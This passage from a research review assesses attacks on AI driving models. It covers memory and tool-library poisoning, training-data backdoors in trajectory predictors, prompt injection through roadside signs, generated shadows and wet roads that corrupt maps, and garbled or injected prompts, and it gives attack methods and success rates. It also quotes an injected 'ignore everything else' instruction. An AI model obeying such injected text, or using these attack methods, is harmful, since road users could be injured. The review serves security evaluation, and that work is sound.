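A retriever converts each scene description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the stored experiences with the most similar embeddings. The attacker searches for trigger words that move a description's embedding into a region that normal descriptions never occupy. The planted examples contain the same words, so their embeddings are the most similar when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the retriever is unlikely to choose them, and the agent's accuracy falls only slightly, from 91.6% before the attack to 91.1%.

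With GPT-3.5 as the agent's language model, all the retrieved examples were planted in 80% of triggered cases. In 68.5% of those, the agent chose the attacker's action, such as a sudden stop. The end-to-end success rate, which counts physical outcomes such as collisions, was 56.8%.

That last number probably overstates the attack's effect. GCG, another method in the same comparison, filled the retrieved set with planted examples in only 18.5% of cases but had an end-to-end rate of 37.8%. Some harm may come from cases where only part of the set was planted. The agent may also cause many of these outcomes without an attack, and *AgentPoison* gives no end-to-end rate for clean runs.

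Long and Li (2025) provide a better comparison in *FuncPoison*, where they ran the same attack on Agent-Driver and measured its planned path against the one a human driver took. The average error rose from 1.46 m to 8.47 m. Errors above 3 m, or collisions, occurred in 80.6% of attacked scenes and 15.5% of clean ones, so the attack caused most of the failures. The separate collision rate rose only from 0.25 to 3.56, apparently in per cent, so even very wrong paths seldom crossed another object in the recorded scenes.

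Long and Li's own attack targets the agent's software tools. Agent-Driver reads short descriptions of the available tools and chooses one, for example to detect nearby objects. An attacker who alters this tool library can lead the agent to a malicious tool that returns false detections, which then pass through the agent's memory, reasoning and planning. The attack raised the path error to 10.52 m. It requires tampering with the car's software or its suppliers' code, and an attacker with that much access could perhaps do more harm in other ways.

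A planted memory may not need a trigger. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes a test in which an in-car assistant based on Llama 3.1 had one stored note with an instruction to keep the speed down because of a minor fault. Across eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. The new speeds passed a safety check that covered only physical limits. Slowing down would have been sensible if the note had been true, so the assistant's mistake was accepting the note.

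All of these tests put the false entry directly into the agent's store, but the attack in *MemPoison* also works on several kinds of agent that select what to store.

### Predictions and decisions

These studies measure quite different outputs, and only some of them test trajectory prediction.

| Study | What changed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Messages in language | The car's driving decisions and their results |
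| *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* | Training data and retrieved knowledge | Driving decisions |
| *AgentPoison* | Stored examples | Driving decisions and their results |
| *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* | One stored note | Target speed |
| Liu and colleagues | Warnings in language | The car's own predicted path and its driving |
| Long and Li | Stored examples and tool descriptions | The car's own planned path |
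| Zhang and colleagues | Shared perception features | The predicted path of another vehicle |

Backdoor research on trajectory prediction began with conventional networks. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes its attack as the first of this kind. Later that year, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues planted backdoors in a predictor called AutoBot by altering 5% to 30% of its nuScenes training scenes (*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, 2023). The trigger was another vehicle's movement, and the attacker aimed to make the model predict that the target vehicle would brake or turn.

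Messaoud and colleagues tested the backdoor by measuring the model's error against the path the attacker wanted, so a low error means a successful attack. The clean model's average displacement error on ordinary scenes was 3.5 m. When the trigger was a vehicle copying another's movement, the error against the attacker's path was about 2.9 m with 10% of the scenes altered and 2.4 m with 30%. At 10%, the error on ordinary scenes changed by no more than 5 cm. A simple braking manoeuvre was a poor trigger because the model learned it badly and became noticeably worse at normal prediction. Combining a manoeuvre with a particular position worked much better and needed only one vehicle, which could be behind the target.

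Newer backdoor studies have moved to larger driving models. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* tests answers to questions about driving scenes but does not test paths. *BadDreamer* (2026) uses a visual trigger to attack a model that predicts future camera images, from which a second network produces the car's own path.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a backdoor test on a language model that predicts how other vehicles will move, such as LC-LLM. Wang and Liu suggest that fabricated reports could teach a traffic-management model false causal relationships, but they tested only changes to the prompt. A test on LC-LLM could alter 7,200 of the 144,000 text examples it learned from, or 5%, the smallest share that Messaoud and colleagues used. The trigger could be an ordinary movement by a neighbouring car, which software in the car running the model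 would measure correctly and write into the prompt.

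## Signs and altered scenery in the camera's view

An attacker can put up a roadside sign without the access to a model's training data or memory that planting a backdoor requires. If the car's model reads text in its camera images, the words on the sign become part of its input.

### Why a model may obey a sign

A driving model has to act on some of the text it sees, such as a "Do Not Enter" sign, but nothing in a camera image proves who put a sign there. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a model can't ignore text in the scene without missing real warnings, but will follow an attacker's text if it accepts everything.

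The way these models process images makes the problem worse. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the models are trained to predict the next word from image and text tokens together. This blurs the boundary between picture and prompt, so words in the picture may act like words in the prompt. The explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly.

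Text in an image can mislead a model either as false evidence, such as a wrong label on an object, or as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) traces the first kind to 2021, when researchers showed that written labels could override the visual content of a picture in CLIP, the public image encoder. Researchers call this kind a typographic attack. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), accuracy dropped by an average of 26% in a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models.

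Chung and colleagues applied the idea to driving by generating a wrong answer to each question about a traffic scene and pasting it into the image. Across four open models, answers to counting questions matched the models' answers for the unaltered images in only 17% to 35% of cases. When the pasted text answered several questions at once, this fell to between 1% and 4%. Adding command-like words to that text weakened the attack on counting questions, with 7% to 14% of answers matching, but strengthened it in a test that included questions about particular objects. The text may therefore have worked partly as evidence and partly as an instruction. All of these results concern answers to questions.

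### How CHAI chooses wording and appearance

CHAI, the sign attack by Burbano and colleagues, searches for a sign that makes a model choose a particular action. The attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see, so the search looks for one sign that works on many practice images:

maximise the number of images i for which model(prompt, image i + sign) = target action

The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the prompt that the driving system gives the model, which is a fairly strong assumption.

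The first stage finds wording for the sign. A second language model generates a short phrase, and software places it in the practice images on a plain, high-contrast sign. The target model then responds to the images, and the result goes back to the second model, which generates another phrase. This process produces a list of up to ten phrases.

The second stage chooses a phrase and an appearance together. It draws random combinations, keeps those that succeed on the most images, and samples similar combinations more often in the next round. The general method can also vary font, size and position, but the driving test varied only the phrase and two colours.

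For that test, Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking or turning left. They added the signs digitally to images from nuScenes. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, neither fine-tuned for driving.

GPT-4o chose the attacker's manoeuvre in 81.8% of cases on the practice images. The table shows how often each model did so on images the search had not used.

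| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a manoeuvre (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The GPT-4o result is strong. The InternVL driving result is much weaker than it looks at 51%, because the model made the attacker's choice in a third of cases even without a sign. Adding the sign raised that rate by 18 points, and each of the two rates has a reported spread of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is easier to mislead because it reads text better.

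*SceneTAP* (2024), an earlier attack, designs a separate text for each image. CHAI beat it by 73% to 6% on the landing task with GPT-4o, and by 92% to 77% on finding the police car.

Appearance mattered as well as wording. In a smaller comparison, where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, listed phrases in plain colours succeeded with GPT-4o in 66% of cases, and the full search succeeded in 84%. Picking the best phrase could explain some of that gain, but in one printed example the same word failed in one set of colours and worked in another. A person would read the same message both times, so part of CHAI's effect does not depend on meaning.

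Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed GPT-4o's choice. Such signs could help an attacker because passers-by might not understand them. There is only one example of each, with no success rates, so the evidence can't show which language works best.

### Printed signs and a small robot car

The DriveLM test used recorded images, so the car never moved in response to the model's choice. The only closed-loop test in a simulator used a drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

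The physical test used a small robot car with a second robot car blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command the attacker wanted, to go forwards, in 4% of cases. It did so in 88% of cases with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate was 17% without a sign, 54% with a sign on the obstacle and 42% with a sign beside it. These percentages appear to count the model's commands for photographs taken from the robot's position, not collisions.

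GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the obstacle. In one, it identified a risk of collision from moving forwards, then treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

In the runs without an attack, Burbano and colleagues removed the sign. A sign with harmless words would have been a better control. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a study of robot arms, included such a control. Neutral text never triggered the attacker's action, while hostile text triggered it in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. This suggests that the content of the text does the harm, at least for that task.

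An attacker may not need to know the system's prompt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests text selected in advance, without querying the target system or knowing what its user would ask. The reported success rates were up to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% with printed text in front of a ground vehicle's camera. The tasks were answering questions, planning and navigation.

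The results of Chang and colleagues, by contrast, show that better reading doesn't always make a model easier to mislead. In image-editing and household tasks, most of their seven models could read text in a picture but seldom acted on it. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, while GPT-4o followed 8% and 65%. However, a car that ignored 96% of genuine warnings would still be unsafe.

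The set-up probably explains much of the difference. In that study, the text in the picture competed with an explicit instruction from the user. DriveLM's questions are about what the car should do, so the sign doesn't compete with another instruction. A car following a navigation command would be somewhere between these two cases. CHAI's driving results also come from models that were old by late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how often a current driving model would obey a sign.

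### Shadows and wet roads

An attacker can also change the scenery without writing anything. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a method for searching for plausible road conditions, such as shadows or wet surfaces, that cause errors in a car's map. It targets MapTR, a conventional neural network that turns six camera images into a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. A planner then uses the map to decide where the car may drive.

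MIRAGE relies on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on real driving scenes:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a code, z.
2. The search adds a small change, δ, and the diffusion model partly redraws the scene from z + δ. The true road layout guides the redrawing, so the lanes should stay where they are.
3. MapTR makes a map from the new images, and the attacker calculates how to adjust δ to make the map worse.
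4. The search repeats this 30 times. It can also use CLIP to steer the changes towards a written description, such as a wet road.

The attacker needs white-box access to MapTR. Wang and colleagues compared MIRAGE with direct pixel changes and with roadside patches that show meaningless patterns. They used each method to try to remove real boundaries from the map in 100 nuScenes scenes and to add false ones in another 100. "False stop" includes any path that ended more than 5 m early or moved more than 3.5 m sideways from the clean path.

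| Goal and measure | Pixel changes | Patches | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove: boundaries found (8.14 in clean scenes) | 2.28 | 6.58 | 3.44 |
| Remove: planned path leaves the road | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| Remove: false stop | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Add: change in boundaries found | −1.82 | −0.06 | +1.88 |
| Add: planned path leaves the road | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Add: false stop | 25% | 5% | 33% |

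Pixel changes were slightly better at removing boundaries. Only MIRAGE increased the number of boundaries found, and steering it towards shadows or wet roads raised the gain to more than two per scene. The study concludes that pixel changes fail entirely at adding boundaries, but the table gives only the net change, so a pixel attack could have added some false boundaries while erasing more real ones. It still caused false stops in 25% of scenes. With 100 scenes, the difference between 25% and 33% could be due to chance.

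The study also reports that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths in the removal test, counting any increase in a path's cost to the planner as corruption. By the same measure, patches corrupted 87% of paths in the other test, even though they hardly changed the map, so the 96% figure is very weak evidence of danger.

MIRAGE's clearest advantage is that simple image filters remove less of its effect. After a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, MapTR detected 7.01 boundaries in the scenes with pixel changes but only 5.12 in MIRAGE's scenes. A purifier based on another diffusion model worked better against added boundaries, removing about three quarters of them. None of the attackers adapted to the filters.

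### Are the changes plausible?

Two vision-language models judged 80% to 84% of MIRAGE's images realistic. They said the same of 97% to 99% of clean images, 28% to 52% of images with pixel changes and at most 9% of images with patches. The test had no human judges. The pixel attack also had a large limit of 0.1, which is about 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Bouzidi and colleagues allowed only 8 on that scale in their tests of end-to-end planners. A smaller limit would have made the pixel changes harder to see, but probably also less effective.

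MIRAGE alters each camera's view separately and doesn't ensure that a shadow in one view lines up with the same shadow in the next. The images may therefore look realistic but show a scene that nobody could create in the real world.

Some of the harmful changes may not be recognisable conditions. In a test on three scenes with the smallest limit on δ, MIRAGE still removed 45% of the boundaries, although the reported image quality implies a typical change of only about 2 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too faint to pass for a shadow or a wet road. The main results also lack a control in which the diffusion model redraws the scene without a harmful δ, so the redrawing could have caused part of the damage.

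Unaltered images provide the best evidence that ordinary scenery can cause these errors. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 nuScenes samples. Most of these errors were minor, but in two groups chosen from the worst samples, the planned path left the road in 24% of cases in one group and 28% in the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested MIRAGE physically by chalking rough copies of its patterns on a closed road. In one test, MapTR's map lost the central divider. In the other, it gained a pedestrian crossing and a small piece of boundary that didn't exist. This shows that marks on a real road can change the map, but not that the changes depended on MIRAGE's patterns, because they ran no control with random chalk marks and the light differed from the original recording.

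### From a false map to a different path

Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to another model by giving the same altered images to VAD, an end-to-end planner. The attacker had used no information about VAD. The table shows how far VAD's planned path moved from its path with clean images.

| Images made to | Measure | Pixel changes | Patches | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
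| Remove boundaries | Average shift | 0.460 m | 0.464 m | 0.538 m |
| Remove boundaries | Largest shift | 0.764 m | 0.777 m | 0.888 m |
| Add boundaries | Average shift | 0.435 m | 0.442 m | 0.454 m |
| Add boundaries | Largest shift | 0.723 m | 0.738 m | 0.714 m |

With the removal images, MIRAGE moved the path about 8 cm further on average than the other two methods. With the images meant to add boundaries, its average lead was only 1 or 2 cm, and its maximum shift was smaller than that of either other method. Wang and colleagues suggest that VAD resists changes to a single frame because it also uses earlier frames, but it used them in both tests, so this does not explain why MIRAGE's lead was so much smaller in the second.

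In the test of adding boundaries, patches barely affected MapTR's map but moved VAD's path by 0.44 m. Most of that shift may therefore be VAD's reaction to any visible change in its input. A control with random changes would have shown how much of the shift this explains. The results also don't show whether the new paths were more dangerous.

These are the only results in this group that concern trajectories, and neither MapTR nor VAD contains a language model. The tests with signs used language models, but they measured answers, choices of manoeuvre or commands. They do not show how far a misleading sign would shift the trajectory predicted by a driving VLA such as Alpamayo.

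### Semantic or sensor attack?

A shadow across the road and a misleading sign are different kinds of attack, although in both cases the camera records the scene accurately and the error arises in how the model interprets the image.

A useful test is whether the attack would still work if an accurate written description replaced the picture. The description would include the words on the sign, so a language model could still follow them. It would also say that a shadow lies across an open road, so the false boundary would disappear. CHAI is therefore mainly a semantic attack, even though colour affects its success. MIRAGE exploits a mistake in perception, which puts it closer to a sensor attack despite the word "semantic" in its title.

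MIRAGE's errors could still reach a language model as text. If the number of lanes in LC-LLM's prompt came from a map with a false boundary, the model would receive a wrong statement about the road and have no image to check it against.

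## Corrupted commands to the driving model

A driving VLA also receives text that doesn't come through a camera, such as a passenger's command, a navigation instruction or the standing prompt that specifies what the model should produce. In May 2026, Teymoorianfard and colleagues published a test of the effects of garbling this text. They changed capitals, scrambled words and added wrong characters in the text given to Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, and left the camera images unchanged. The changes were meant to keep the text readable and its meaning the same.

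The stated concern is speech recognition errors in a noisy car, but the main tests garble the models' default 29-token prompt. A developer normally writes such a prompt once, so cabin noise would not affect it, although an intruder in the car's software could. A smaller test, closer to the stated concern, garbled the navigation commands that Alpamayo 1.5 accepts as a separate input. This produced a wrong path in 12.4% of scenes, compared with 11.5% for the default prompt.

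### Up to 100 attempts at each scene

The open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes. For each one, the attacker tried up to 100 garbled versions of the prompt and stopped at the first success.

Another language model judged whether the reasoning had changed. It split each explanation into four parts: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. If Alpamayo wrote that it was slowing down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, the object would be that vehicle and the planned action would be slowing down. The judging model then scored each part from 0 to 1 for how far it differed from the explanation for the clean prompt, and a score above a set threshold counted as a successful attack. Explanations at least twice as long as the clean one also counted as successes, as did missing explanations. A path counted as wrong if min-ADE, the error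 of the best candidate path, rose by more than 1 m.

| What changed | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 76.5% | 43.6% |
| Relation to the car | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| Implied risk | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| Planned action | 83.2% | 42.9% |
| Reasoning at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No reasoning | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Wrong path | 33.6% | 11.5% |

Successful attacks on the content of the reasoning took 6.8 to 10.5 attempts on average, depending on the model and the part of the reasoning. Heavier garbling worked more often, but the lightest level tested still produced a wrong path from Alpamayo 1 in 25% of scenes. Prompt length mattered more, with the rate rising from 15% for a 12-token prompt to 53% for a 51-token prompt.

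Some of these successes may not be caused by the garbling, because Alpamayo can give different answers to the same input. *Alpamayo-R1* says that the action expert starts each path from random noise and refines it over several steps. A hundred attempts with a clean prompt might therefore also produce a few poor paths and some unusual explanations. Running the clean prompt 100 times and applying the same success rule would check this, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues report no such test. The objection would be weaker if every attempt used the same random seed.

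Two results suggest that chance plays some part. The overall reasoning score still counted as changed in 69% of scenes at the lightest level of garbling, compared with 84% at the standard level, and in 43% of scenes even after a text normaliser had tried to repair the prompt. But chance alone would not explain why a 51-token prompt was more than three times as vulnerable as a 12-token one, so the garbling clearly has some effect, though it is uncertain how much of the 34% it accounts for.

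### One corruption at each step

The closed-loop test used 50 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, which rebuilds recorded drives in 3D and generates new camera images when the car leaves its recorded path. At each step, the model received one randomly garbled prompt, and the car followed the resulting path. The attacker no longer searched for a harmful version. Alpamayo 1 went off course in 72% of clips and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%.

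Alpamayo 1's attack success rates of 34% in open loop and 72% in closed loop use different success criteria, so they don't show that the attack is twice as effective in closed loop. Raising the closed-loop threshold from an extra 0.5 m to an extra 1 m, still for four steps in a row, lowers the rates to 58% for Alpamayo 1 and 34% for Alpamayo 1.5, but the tests differ in other ways too. The open-loop attacker can try 100 garbled versions of a prompt and keep a single harmful one. The closed-loop attacker can't choose among versions, but garbles the prompt again at every step, and each error changes where the car is at the next step. The two tests also use different scenes.

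The closed-loop test also had no repeated clean runs to show how much the car's path varies without an attack, and NVIDIA's own results show that some variation is normal. Over 75 difficult scenarios, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an off-road rate of 11%, plus or minus 2 points, and a close-encounter rate of 3%, also plus or minus 2. The average varies less in larger tests. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the description published with the model, reports an average of 0.73 ± 0.01 kilometres between incidents over 910 scenarios. Even when the average is stable, individual clips may end differently from run to run, and two clean runs could easily be half a metre apart without either car leaving the road.

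Teymoorianfard and colleagues report inconsistent closed-loop results for reasoning. In the main text, the content of the reasoning changed in 48% to 62% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the detailed results for the standard four-step rule, the ranges are 78% to 90% and 76% to 82%, respectively. The figures in the main text are closer to the detailed results for changes that lasted eleven steps.

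### Did the driving become less safe?

In the open-loop test, some safety metrics improved under attack. When garbled text changed the content of Alpamayo 1's reasoning, the collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rate stayed the same or rose by up to 1.4 points. These rates cover only the scenes in which the attack succeeded, so the percentages can represent very few collisions. The table converts them into approximate numbers of scenes.

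| Successful attack | Alpamayo 1: scenes | Change in collisions | Alpamayo 1.5: scenes | Change in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of reasoning | 149 to 173 | 1 to 2 fewer | 82 to 122 | 0 to 1 more |
| Reasoning at least twice as long | 48 | 1 fewer | 20 | 1 more |
| No reasoning | 9 | Almost none | 17 | 1 more |
| Wrong path | 66 | 4 more | 22 | 2 more |

Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo 1.5 harder to attack but more dangerous when an attack succeeds. A difference of one or two scenes is too small to support the claim about danger. The evidence that wrong paths are more dangerous is somewhat stronger, since collisions increased for both models. Time to collision also fell, by 145 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1 and 132 for Alpamayo 1.5. The near-encounter rate is less useful because, even without an attack, it was above 60% in most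 groups of scenes.

The closed-loop results are also mixed. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions, and wrong-lane and off-road incidents began 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average for the two models. But Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road in clean runs, and in some tests garbled text made this less frequent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say this shouldn't count as an improvement, because any disturbance to an unstable run can move the car away from its original failure. That is reasonable, but a disturbance can also turn a safe run into a failure by chance, so the extra collisions should be treated with the same caution.

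Measurements from just before the incidents are inconclusive. Before six off-road incidents with Alpamayo 1, the car was on average only 3 cm further off course than in the clean run. Before two wrong-lane incidents with Alpamayo 1.5, it was about 2 m closer to the reference path than in the clean run. Before collisions, the average extra deviation was 0.67 m, which fits the expected pattern better, but there were only four collisions.

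### How longer reasoning delays the car

A model that reasons before it acts can also be slowed down. Earlier attacks, such as *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) and *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), make text-only models write very long reasoning. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say these methods are hard to apply directly to a driving VLA, because a prompt does not directly control its reasoning. They used random garbling instead and found that the delay grew in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens.

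The timings in *Alpamayo-R1* show how much time this could cost. Processing the images and other inputs takes about 20 milliseconds, and producing the path takes 9. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes another 70, or 1.75 milliseconds per token. The total is therefore roughly

time in milliseconds = 29 + 1.75 × number of reasoning tokens

A normal cycle takes 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 that NVIDIA gives as a typical limit for real-time driving. Doubling the reasoning to 80 tokens would raise the total to 169 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel about a metre during the extra 70 milliseconds. One such delay would rarely matter, but a model that repeatedly missed its deadline would be steering from old images.

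Long delays seldom persisted in the closed-loop test, where the attack needed to make the reasoning only 25% longer than normal. That increase would add about 18 milliseconds to a 40-token explanation. It lasted for four steps in a row in 8% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5, and occurred in at least one step in 44% and 38% of clips, respectively. A developer could limit the delay by capping the number of reasoning tokens, but the path would then sometimes depend on an unfinished explanation.

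### Clearly written malicious instructions

Garbled text affected Alpamayo more than clearly written malicious text seemed to. Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote malicious prompts, some obvious and others plausible, to change the model's perception, risk assessment or planning. None increased the average path error (min-ADE), which was 0.93 m with the normal prompt and between 0.84 and 0.88 m with the malicious ones. The reasoning changed by only 0.08 to 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1.

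The results for garbled prompts and clean malicious prompts are hard to compare directly. The garbled prompts had up to 100 attempts per scene and counted as successful if one worked. The results for clean malicious prompts are averages without any search, and averages can obscure a few scenes in which a prompt had a large effect. Comparing malicious and ordinary prompts after garbling is better because both had the same number of attempts. The success rate for wrong paths was 35.0% with malicious prompts and 33.6% with ordinary ones, so the malicious meaning added almost nothing.

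Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, found that one plainly written sentence could stop a driving model from producing a path at all. They tested three models that predict the car's own path on 5,689 frames from nuScenes, and changed the prompt in five ways:

- **Character errors:** software added, deleted or reordered characters at random.
- **Missing words:** software deleted whole words, as if part of the message had been lost.
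- **Driver commands:** a short order followed the normal prompt. Some orders were harmless and others told the car to break traffic law.
- **Passenger conversation:** the prompt included a remark about the drive, such as doubt over what a speed-limit sign had said.
- **Injected instruction:** a fixed sentence, placed at the beginning, middle or end, told the model to ignore everything else and reply with a meaningless word.

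The table gives the average path error over three seconds for valid outputs and the number of invalid outputs, which did not contain a usable path.

| Change to the prompt | RoboDriveVLM (0.39 m clean) | DriveVLM (0.69 m clean) | OpenEMMA (0.95 m clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 0.42 m, 0 invalid | 1.83 m, 19 invalid | 1.08 m, 58 invalid |
| Missing words | 1.35 m, 0 invalid | 0.80 m, 7 invalid | 1.06 m, 51 invalid |
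| Driver commands | 0.43 m, 0 invalid | 0.69 m, 5 invalid | 1.08 m, 37 invalid |
| Passenger conversation | 0.44 m, 0 invalid | 0.71 m, 101 invalid | 1.06 m, 2,919 invalid |
| Injected instruction | 0.40 m, 2,916 invalid | 0.92 m, 673 invalid | 1.10 m, 2,490 invalid |

The injected instruction made 51% of RoboDriveVLM's outputs invalid but left the remaining paths almost as accurate as before, perhaps because it worked in some positions and failed in others. An invalid output is easier to handle than a wrong path because simple software can detect that the path is missing and switch to a backup. Without a backup, the car would have no new path in about half the frames.

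The score that Liao and colleagues use to combine these effects hides the difference. It multiplies the relative path error by a penalty for invalid outputs:

score = (error with changed prompt / clean error) × (1 + share of invalid outputs)

RoboDriveVLM scores 151% for the injected instruction, which causes half of all paths to be lost, and 344% for missing words, which make the paths less accurate. Lower is better, so by this measure the injected instruction is less than half as bad as missing words.

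After the researchers briefly retrained the model on 32 test samples, its invalid outputs fell from 2,916 to 32. They describe this as adapting the model to each kind of corruption before the test, so the drop does not show whether the model would resist a different sentence.

### Why Alpamayo and RoboDriveVLM reacted differently

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies gave their models different kinds of instruction. The malicious prompts for Alpamayo were meant to change how it understood or planned the drive. The closest equivalent for RoboDriveVLM, the driver commands, also had little effect on its average path. The sentence that caused RoboDriveVLM's invalid outputs was an instruction to abandon the task. Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't report giving Alpamayo such an instruction.

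The models also differ in how they output a path, which probably affects what an injected instruction can do. RoboDriveVLM writes its path as ordinary text, so an instruction that makes it write something else leaves no path. In Alpamayo, a separate action expert always produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. An injected instruction might spoil the reasoning, and with it the path, but it can't make the action expert output text instead.

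Training may be another reason. Liao and colleagues started from LLaVA-Interleave, a general vision-language model, and fine-tuned it for two passes through nuScenes. The fine-tuned model may have kept much of its original tendency to follow instructions. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of driving and 700,000 examples of driving explanations. If most of those examples came with the same prompt, training would have done little to make Alpamayo's output depend on the prompt's content. An unusual spelling could still affect the output, because garbled words break into tokens that rarely appeared in that position during training. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it.

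A system's vulnerability to corrupted commands depends on more than its base model. Liao and colleagues rebuilt OpenEMMA and DriveVLM with the same LLaVA model, yet the injected instruction made 44% of OpenEMMA's outputs invalid and only 12% of DriveVLM's. They think DriveVLM did better because it works through several rounds of questions, so one bad sentence has less influence. The same design may have made character errors more harmful, since a mistake in an early answer carries over into later ones.

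It is also unclear why Alpamayo 1.5 was more robust than Alpamayo 1. Teymoorianfard and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, but according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), the new version also has a different vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and accepts driving commands in ordinary language. Any of these changes could have helped. Learning from varied commands, for example, might have made the model less sensitive to unusual wording. Alpamayo 1.5 is the more relevant model for future products, since NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) describes it as ready for commercial use, while the first model's licence required a separate agreement for that. The garbled-text study did not include Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer model that NVIDIA says can now also run in AlpaSim.

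### When the text gives the route

Changes to the text should matter more when the car depends on it for directions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested this with LMDrive and BEVDriver, two models that combine sensor data with written directions, such as an order to turn left at the next junction. Each model drove in the CARLA simulator with the original directions and with four kinds of altered ones. The routes, weather, traffic and random seed stayed the same.

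Paraphrased directions kept the original meaning. Ambiguous directions left out details such as which way to turn, and noisy ones contained typos or odd capitals. Misleading directions were presented as authoritative orders for a different manoeuvre. The table gives the average driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Directions | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
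|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Ambiguous | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Noisy | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

Misleading directions halved the scores on short routes, mostly because the cars did not finish. But the false directions replaced the original ones, so a car that obeyed them was following the only written directions it had. The result shows that whoever controls this text can control the route. Because the models never received false and genuine directions together, it does not show that an authoritative tone can override a genuine command.

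The ambiguous directions have a similar problem. If the text calls for a turn without giving the direction, the model has to guess and will inevitably make some wrong turns. The test gave neither model a way to get clarification.

Paraphrases and typing errors are a fairer test of robustness, but the results are erratic. On full routes, noisy directions raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points when they came from fixed templates and lowered it by 5.0 points when GPT-4o wrote them. Paraphrases raised the score by 5.1 points with templates and 8.0 with GPT-4o. Hamid and colleagues suggest that some new wordings happened to help on routes where the model often failed anyway. Random variation is at least as likely an explanation, and they report no repeated runs with the original directions that could rule it out.

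The drops on short routes are more consistent, but they all depend on the same baseline. If LMDrive scored unusually well by chance in its run with the original directions, every altered version would look harmful. It lost between 14 and 15 points with template paraphrases, ambiguous directions and typing errors alike, which is a little suspicious, since leaving out the direction of a turn should do more harm than a typing error. The pattern was more plausible with GPT-4o's wording, where LMDrive lost 34 points with ambiguous directions and 15 with typing errors.

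These failures can't be identified from infraction penalties alone. On full routes, BEVDriver committed fewer penalised infractions with every kind of altered instruction because it covered less of the route. Hamid and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of the route completed.

Alpamayo 1.5 may be just as easy to misdirect as LMDrive and BEVDriver. NVIDIA designed it to follow commands such as "turn left in 200 m", so a false but clearly written command could send it the wrong way. The published tests of its navigation input changed the spelling of commands but kept their meaning. A more useful test would swap left for right and measure how often the model follows the false command when the cameras show that the turn is blocked or illegal.

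## Whether changing the reasoning changes the trajectory

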